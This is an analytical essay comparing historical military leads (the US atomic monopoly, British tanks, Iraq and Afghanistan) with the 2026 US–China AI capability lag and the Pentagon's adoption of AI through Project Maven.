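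| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The two series differ by more than a factor of two for 1947 and 1948, but both show a very small stockpile until 1948. Technicians built the early bombs largely by hand. Tests in the Pacific in spring 1948 proved designs that got more explosive power from the same material. Production of the Mark 4, the first mass-produced bomb, began in March 1949. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb five months later.

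The air force would also have had trouble dropping the bombs it had. Avey (2019) reports in *Tempting Fate* that from 1946 to mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 B-29 bombers could carry an atomic bomb. All of them belonged to a single group at Roswell, New Mexico, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the crews together could ready two a day, so the 50 bombs in the 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days.

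General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, in late 1948 and ordered a practice attack. No crew hit the target. In half of the 303 runs, the bomb would have missed by more than 10,100 feet, nearly two miles, which was too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

Secrecy made planning harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control. McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew. Even the committee that estimated Soviet military strength for the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not know the scale or timing of any American atomic attack, so it could not judge how much an attack would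 slow a Soviet advance.

The monopoly lasted four years, and the Americans needed most of that time to turn the technology into usable weapons. Their advantage in such weapons was probably greatest after the monopoly ended. The official American total reached 841 bombs in 1952, when the Soviet Union had about 50 by the usual estimates.

### What the planners thought the bombs would do

In May 1949 a committee of officers from all three services gave the Joint Chiefs its assessment of an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, examined the war plan then in force, under which bombers would strike 70 urban areas in about 30 days. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, with oil refining suffering most.

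They did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender. They thought it would confirm Soviet propaganda for most of the population and strengthen the will to fight. They also thought it would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages of fuel and equipment would weaken the army later. Their doubt about a surrender was plausible, since the Soviet Union had just won a war in which it lost around 27 million people.

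The estimate was also generous to the bombers. The committee was told to assume that every bomb reached its target area, and it assumed that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. In LeMay's exercise the equivalent distance was more than three times as great. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the conclusions but considered those about psychological effects to be informed opinion on a controversial matter. Harmon and his colleagues still wanted the bomb used early in any war, because nothing else could do serious damage so fast and it would reduce Allied casualties afterwards.

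Soviet armies in Europe gave Moscow a way to counter the American bomb. According to Avey, the British estimated in March 1949 that the West could field ten divisions there, each with ten thousand or more soldiers. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in eastern Europe and about 140 more at home. American officials thought these forces could overrun the continent in six months, and some analysts said two. Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but American planners still expected to retreat first, bomb for months and then mobilise for another invasion of Europe. If the United States had issued an ultimatum and then had to act on it, the countries it most wanted to protect would have come under Soviet occupation.

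### How long the Americans thought they had

American analysts expected the monopoly to last about twice as long as it did. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that one could appear before 1953. In July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr), they did so again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test. British intelligence came somewhat closer, forecasting January 1951.

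The mistake came mostly from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the Americans and British had bought up supplies elsewhere. But from the end of 1946, sources inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making extremely pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from ore. The works was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The analysts trusted the surveys instead, and concluded that the Soviet programme could not be as big as the calcium implied. They did not know that the programme was using ore from the Urals.

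They also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project. This did not account for what the Soviet Union gained from spies, German scientists and knowing that a bomb would work.

A government that cannot tell how far its rival's programme has advanced can easily waste a lead. Anyone who relied on the July 1948 estimate would have expected the monopoly to last about five more years, but it ended fourteen months later.

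### The case for striking first

Several prominent people in the 1940s wanted the United States to fight a preventive war, or at least threaten one, while its monopoly lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had atomic bombs, and was prepared to carry out the threat. He thought a one-sided nuclear war would be less terrible than a later one in which both sides had the bomb. In *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of George Quester's book on the subject, Blackwell names others whom Quester counts as advocates, including Winston Churchill, LeMay, the mathematician John von Neumann and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. The historian Gian Gentile found that the idea was also widespread in American military thinking, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful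 national ideal.

In *Nuclear monopoly* (2000), Quester sets out the strongest form of the argument for preventive war, that a war fought with a few crude atomic bombs might have prevented one fought with hydrogen bombs on both sides. He attributes American restraint chiefly to the country's politics, because in his view a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also doubts that victory would have permanently solved the problem of nuclear weapons.

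That doubt seems right. The officers under Harmon concluded that bombing would not bring surrender. If so, the United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union or bomb it again every few years. American intelligence knew of some Soviet nuclear sites, such as the uranium works at Elektrostal near Moscow, but understood the programme too poorly to be confident of destroying it.

Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) puts more weight on military strength. He found that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common in Washington up to 1954. He argued that the United States behaved cautiously in 1950, when its leaders felt unready for a major war, and more boldly once rearmament had taken effect.

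It is hard to choose between these explanations for the monopoly years, because a government that was both reluctant and unready would have acted the same way. The next few years provide a little evidence for Quester's explanation. By 1954 the United States had 1,703 bombs, many times the Soviet total, yet at the end of that year President Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war. However, the Soviet Union could by then have destroyed several cities in western Europe, which gave even a government with no scruples a reason for restraint.

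### Whether the monopoly won any concessions

Scholars still disagree about how much a nuclear monopoly helps in a dispute. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states tend to win crises against non-nuclear opponents, and to win them quickly. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons deter attacks but are poor tools for forcing concessions. Avey, who reviews both positions, counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with nineteen in which neither side had nuclear weapons. He argues that non-nuclear states fight nuclear ones when they can keep the threat they pose small enough that a nuclear strike would do the nuclear state more harm than good.

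In June 1948, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and waterways to the western sectors of Berlin. It hoped to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state or else to push them out of the city. The blockade is the best evidence that the American monopoly did not control Soviet behaviour.

But Stalin kept the confrontation limited. Western aircraft supplied the city, and Soviet forces did not attack them or jam their radar. Soviet officers kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed air traffic into Berlin. The western sectors could still buy food and coal from the Soviet zone. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in return for little more than a conference. The West kept its access to Berlin, and West Germany came into being.

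Avey thinks fear of the bomb contributed to this caution. Andrei Gromyko, a senior Soviet diplomat, recalled that the general staff worried about what even ten or fifteen bombs could do to Soviet cities. But Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a possible American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. They had other reasons to stop, including the success of the airlift and a Western counter-blockade that hurt the Soviet zone's economy. The one American attempt at a nuclear signal came in July 1948, when Washington sent B-29s to Britain, but none could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviet leadership probably knew that.

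Even if Avey is right, the monopoly helped the United States hold what it had rather than impose terms. At the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945, Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov deliberately took a hard line to show that the bomb did not frighten him. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and the Soviet Union would give up building a bomb. The Soviets refused and continued their bomb program. Avey agrees with the historian David Holloway that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

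Until at least 1948, the main limits on the United States were its small number of atomic bombs and its poor ability to deliver them. Even as both improved, it was unwilling to start a war. It also had no settlement in view that was worth a war, because Stalin would have fought rather than accept the terms it wanted most, a non-nuclear Soviet Union and free governments in eastern Europe.

### British tanks, 1916 to 1918

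Britain's lead in tanks was shorter and had even less effect. The army first used them on the Somme on 15 September 1916. It had 49, and about a third broke down or got stuck before the attack began. They frightened some German units and helped take a few villages, but they moved no faster than a walking man, and using them revealed the secret for a small gain. France sent its own tanks into battle seven months later.

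At Cambrai in November 1917 the British attacked with more than 400 tanks and advanced up to five miles in a day, a great distance on the Western Front. By evening they had lost 179 tanks, many to breakdowns and ditches, and they had too few fresh troops to push through the gap they had made. Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and soon retook much of the ground. At Amiens in August 1918 about 400 fighting tanks led a much more successful attack, but only a handful were fit for action by the fifth day.

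Germany barely tried to copy the tank. It built about twenty and used more captured British ones than its own. It relied instead on field guns, armour-piercing bullets and wider trenches, which were enough to keep the tank from deciding the war by itself. Tanks saved many British lives in 1918, but so did better artillery, and Germany was also running out of men by then.

Britain's tanks were too few and too unreliable during the First World War, and afterwards the army failed to settle on a doctrine for using them. Britain had more experience with tanks than any other country, and in 1927 it assembled an experimental force of tanks, motorised infantry and artillery on Salisbury Plain. The army disbanded the force within two years. Money was short, the army's main work was policing the empire, and its officers disagreed about what tanks were for. Germany formed its armoured divisions in 1935,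 four years before Britain completed a comparable force.

### Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003

By the start of this century, the United States had widely adopted computers and precision weapons. About two-thirds of the bombs and missiles its aircraft used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were guided, up from fewer than one in ten in 1991. Its opponents were far weaker than those in the other cases. By Avey's figures, the United States spent 216 times as much per soldier as Afghanistan in 2001 and 80 times as much as Iraq in 2003.

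The campaigns were correspondingly fast. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001. A few hundred special forces soldiers and CIA officers worked with local militias and directed the aircraft to their targets. Kabul fell on 13 November, and the Taliban lost Kandahar, their last major city, in early December. American and British troops invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, and American troops took Baghdad on 9 April. Fewer than 150 Americans had died when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May.

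Bartholomees's distinction between winning a campaign and winning a war fits what followed. In Afghanistan the victors set up a new government without the Taliban, who recovered in Pakistan and were fighting across much of the south by 2006. The United States signed a withdrawal agreement with them in 2020, and they retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last American soldiers had left. In Iraq the occupation authority dissolved the army and dismissed senior members of the ruling party in May 2003, leaving hundreds of thousands of men out of work, many of them armed. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers had died there by the end of 2011.

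Cheap civilian electronics also reduced the American edge. Insurgents in Iraq set off roadside bombs with mobile phones, cordless telephones and garage-door openers. The United States responded by spending billions of dollars on jammers and armoured vehicles. The insurgents bought the parts they needed from the same computer industry that had made American weapons accurate, though they could not have matched an American aircraft or tank.

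The United States had enough guided bombs, and good enough delivery and doctrine, to destroy the Afghan and Iraqi governments within weeks, but the political settlements failed. Bombing could not make Afghans or Iraqis accept new rulers, and policing a country takes many soldiers for many years. The United States could not always impose terms even on the Iraqi government it had made possible. In 2011 it wanted to keep some troops in Iraq, but Iraqi leaders would not guarantee them immunity from local courts, so the troops left. Three years later the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, and American forces returned. The US Army's history, *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (2019), concluded that Iran appeared to be the war's only victor.

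## How far AI leaders are ahead of their followers

In the second half of 2026, estimates of the American lead over China in AI ranged from a couple of weeks to about nine months. Most of the measured lags fall between four and eight months, and much of the disagreement between estimates comes from differences in what they compare. American analysts in the 1940s had little evidence of how far the Soviet bomb programme lagged behind their own. Followers in AI are easier to observe because most leading Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which outsiders can test.

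### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This criterion is lenient, because the open model had to come out ahead in only 5 percent of simulated reruns of the scores. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

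The gap in scores suggests an even longer lag. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represent about seven months of progress. The four-month figure is shorter partly because Epoch measures the lag from the last day the matched closed model led, rather than from its release.

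The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap as the time between model releases and tests only cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

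In May 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI uses a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model at the same time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to an American model from the previous December, and similar on cyber tasks to one from February.

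Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at "six to nine months", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer figure for cyber skills alone, which concerns GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

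| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter criterion |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
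| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmark can change the estimated lead by half a year. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI's eight-month estimate came from tests it had fixed in advance, some of them non-public. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

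Easy tests also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of advanced school mathematics problems, slightly more than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. For the same reason, the 3 percent gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026) is weak evidence of how far ahead in time the United States is. It compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single leaderboard, where only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

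The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison, and it is smallest just after a follower's release and just before the leader's next one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a widely used index after its release in July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that the model had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better ones. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

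The leading open-weight models in 2026 were mostly Chinese, but the gap between open and closed models is not quite the same as the gap between China and the United States. An open model also matters to states other than its developer's. If a Chinese company publishes a model four months behind the frontier, every government with enough chips is at most four months behind.

### What a four-month lag means

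METR, a research nonprofit, rates models by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that they complete half the time. Suppose this length doubles every four months and the leader's model can now handle 16-hour tasks. A follower four months behind has a model that can handle 8-hour tasks, as the leader's could four months ago. In general:

**follower's task length = leader's task length × 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)**

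With a doubling time of four months, a follower four months behind a leader at 16 hours would be at 8 hours, and a follower eight months behind would be at 4 hours. If the doubling time were eight months instead, a follower four months behind would be at about 11 hours. The same lag in months is therefore a bigger difference in ability when progress is faster.

The military value of a model that can handle tasks twice as long depends on the job. If the job is sorting intelligence reports that each take a person an hour, both sides' models are probably good enough. If it involves tasks that take a person 10 hours, the leader's model succeeds more than half the time and the follower's less than half, but the follower reaches a 50% success rate in under six weeks. Many military jobs also need a success rate far above 50%, and METR's tasks are mostly software work with no enemy interfering.

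Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, fitted curves to METR's data and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. It estimated that the length of task open models could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. They showed no sign of doing so by late November, when the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index that had ranked Kimi K3 third and Anthropic's best scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Part of that gap reflects a change in the index's tests, but the article suggested that the lag could grow to nine months.

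### How followers catch up

Some ideas spread without theft, because researchers publish, gossip and change jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Knowing that something works also encourages others to try it, as it did with the Soviet bomb. Staff movement may be starting to favour China. The Next Web (2026), citing a Stanford survey, reported that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

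Distillation is easier to measure than gossip because the follower has to send the stronger model large numbers of questions or tasks. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that, by Anthropic's count, three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges. Distillation is also an ordinary way to make a small, cheap model from a large one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system, but it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model does or remove the need for computing power.

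ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how ability has risen with computing power in the past, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks the Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The remaining 6.5 months or so is close to the lag that Epoch observed, but the agreement is weak support because there is little evidence behind the distillation estimate.

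American companies have begun to restrict distillation by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic reported early evidence that this had cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent, though the company was assessing its own defences. ChinaTalk points out that followers can still buy access through resellers and can see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by about six months, effective defences should make the lag grow noticeably.

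Stealing a model's weights would shorten the lead much more abruptly, although the leader would regain one with its next version.

American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how several prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. This speeds up American companies, so open publication helps the leader as well as the follower.

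### Pauses and delayed releases

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several AI researchers have proposed that American laboratories slow down to leave more time for safety work. If Chinese laboratories kept working at the same speed, each month of a complete American pause would shorten the American lead by a month. Amodei therefore argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

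But Chinese laboratories might not keep the same speed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through American models, smuggled chips and espionage. The second part would shrink if American progress slowed, because there would be fewer advances to copy. How much is uncertain, and a follower that had not yet absorbed existing American ideas could keep catching up for some time.

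The effect also depends on what a laboratory gives up. ChinaTalk argues that cutting computing power would shorten the lead less than many people expect, because each further step in ability requires several times more computing power. By IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, so each doubling adds a little over three months. American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would then lose about three months of their lead, rather than half of it. This assumes that every doubling adds the same amount of time, which may not be true.

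If American laboratories keep developing models but delay each release by six months, Chinese laboratories must wait six months longer to distil them. Because benchmarks mostly cover released models, the gap could look smaller during the delay even if it had stayed the same or grown.

### Why equal models would not mean parity

American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. In November 2026 the United States announced further restrictions. It had already tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, reportedly delayed releases as a result. Anthropic argues that stronger controls and less distillation,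 both of which would benefit it commercially, would secure a commanding American lead by 2028.

Chip controls lengthen the lead only to the extent that a lack of computing power holds the follower back. AI Futures Project estimated the American advantage in computing power at fivefold, much lower than IFP's figure for the top laboratories, and expected China to be only three to six months behind. One reason is that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. DeepSeek is also moving to Chinese-made chips, which could weaken the controls over time.

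Even if China closed the gap in model quality, it would have fewer chips to run its models on. Suppose two states have the same model, but one has 16 times the computing power. When the weaker state can run 1,000 copies, the stronger one can run 16,000. It can monitor more radio channels at once, make more attempts at a hard problem, and still have chips left for experiments on the next model. Extra copies would matter less in a job with a natural limit, such as watching drone feeds, where they add little once every feed has a copy watching it.

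Cheaper models partly make up for scarce chips. In AISI's simulated network attack, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model got less far, and list prices reflect profit margins as well as computing power.

Some armies lack the hardware to run a published model. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A unit in the field without a reliable link to a data centre may therefore be much more than four months behind.

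### Secret models and faster research

Outsiders cannot measure models that laboratories have not released or shared for testing. ChinaTalk adds two months, a personal estimate, to Epoch's seven-month estimate because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A secret Chinese military model would shorten the real lead, and public benchmarks would not reveal it.

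The measured lags show how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but the window of advantage depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model to match Mythos "within months".

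The past is an even weaker guide if AI begins to speed up AI research. If the leader's research doubled in speed and the follower's did not, the leader would make what used to be a year's progress in six months, and the follower would fall further behind every month. The follower would speed up too if it could copy the model that did the research and had the chips to run enough copies.

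## How fast armed forces have put AI to use

A follower may be only months behind in AI models, but its armed forces still have to build those models into their daily work. The best-documented example of how long that takes is Project Maven, a US military AI programme that began in 2017, first made a large difference in a war in 2022, and passed 100,000 users in 2026.

### Project Maven

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed using AI to search it. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration of software that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, approved the project.

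Much of the public record comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), because the programme has a classified budget and is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of the book, warns that some of the people Manson interviewed may have given her a curated view.

Work wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017, and the team met his deadline. Special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom human analysts had missed. But more than half of its detections were still wrong. The algorithms also did worse on unfamiliar terrain. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, gives success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan and 30 percent in the Philippines,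 where the background was jungle instead of dust.

From 2018, Cukor had several organisations build prototypes of a platform for the results. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the one that became the Maven Smart System. It shows satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map, marks possible targets, and passes requests to strike them up the chain of command.

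In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, began testing the system for targeting. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed the people involved and watched them work. Developers produced new versions in 90-day cycles timed to match the corps' exercises, so soldiers soon found out whether a change helped. When different weather made an algorithm less accurate, the soldiers told the developers, who improved it. The corps' commander judged progress by how efficiently the corps could find and hit targets, so the developers could change direction without breaking a contract.

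Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By May the corps was frequently using Maven to send Ukraine the locations of possible targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

The system then spread through the American armed forces. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a new contract in May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. A year later it reportedly had more than 20,000 users, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months. The user counts imply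 that it doubled about every six months before January 2026 and took about eight months to double after that, although the second period included a war.

In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

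| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Maven, April 2017 | First use in the field, end of 2017 | 8 months |
| Approval of Maven, April 2017 | Frequent use in a major war, May 2022 | 5 years |
| Approval of Maven, April 2017 | Over 100,000 users, September 2026 | 9 years 5 months |
| Deal to put the language model Claude on classified networks, November 2024 | Use in the war with Iran, from February 2026 | Under 16 months |

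The intervals in the first three rows would each be about five years longer if counted from the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. The end point is also uncertain. Only about one in thirty of the department's roughly three million people uses Maven, but most of the others have no part in choosing targets.

The time in the last row is much shorter because Claude, Anthropic's language model, went into a platform that already had data feeds, trained users and permission to run on secret networks. A force that has built such a platform can adopt a better model much faster than it adopted the first.

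### Faster targeting, uncertain accuracy

Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many consider that cell the most efficient in American history. The 20 did this in exercises, where no real enemy was trying to hide.

AI also accounted for only part of the improvement. Cukor said that before such systems existed, analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Ordinary software that brought the data together could have saved much of that labour. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, says Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems.

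Language models seem to have made Maven faster. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day without them and 5,000 with them.

In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. People still approve each target, but Manson says the process now moves so fast that they are losing the ability to check it. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At the same error rate, a cell that approves five times as many targets also makes five times as many mistakes.

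### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the strategy assumes that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. Paul Scharre of CNAS describes two of its orders in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). A "barrier removal board" meets every month and can waive any restriction on AI not set by law. Any office that refuses an authorised user's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

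The department has since reported that more than a million of the three million people with access to the language models on its networks have used them. Some of this use began before the strategy, since the department opened GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI site, in December 2025. The figure counts people who have used a model and doesn't measure how much their work has changed.

Progress has been slower with hardware. The Replicator initiative, begun in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to spend over $1 billion on 340,000 small drones by 2027, and the army wants at least a million by 2028. But Scharre notes that the industry to build drones at that scale does not yet exist.

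The department also lacks secure computing power. James Mazol, a senior research official, told Harper's conference audience that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres. Troops at the front cannot rely on any data centre, because an enemy will try to cut their connection to it. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, and that an army project to build AI for units with poor communications was still at an early stage.

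### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first developer to put frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Maven's language tools depended on its models. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. When they renegotiated the terms, the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

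In early 2026 the Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a step it had never taken against an American firm. The label requires the Pentagon's suppliers to remove Claude from anything they make for it. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

In mid-July the Air Force sent several large contractors a letter ordering them to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later the contractors learned that they did not have to do so immediately, though a court case could change that again, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays New York Times reporting. Meanwhile the National Security Agency kept testing an Anthropic model for cyber operations.

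The Pentagon could not easily switch AI suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said it had relied on a single vendor and that fitting another company's model into classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

Maven had lost suppliers before. Google decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Another company then maintained Google's algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

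None of these disputes stopped adoption, and the number of Maven users doubled during the latest one. But they did force the Pentagon and its contractors to spend time replacing, or preparing to replace, software that already worked. Scharre argued in March 2026 that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change hold back military AI more than ethics policies do. The dispute with Anthropic partly supports him, because the company's conditions ruled out two uses of Claude while the Pentagon's ban covered all of them. The Pentagon did have a practical reason to object to those conditions, since a supplier that forbids some uses might forbid more during a war.

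These cases complicate Ding and Dafoe's theory that a strong civilian industry helps armed forces adopt a general-purpose technology. American companies gave the Pentagon early access to the best models, but they could refuse its terms or stop working with it.

### What is known about China

The Cipher Brief claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its armed forces "tomorrow", while the United States "has to pass a bill first". This exaggerates the difference, since the Pentagon put Claude on classified networks without a new law. But Chinese companies probably have less freedom to refuse military work, which could shorten the time China needs to turn AI into military advantage.

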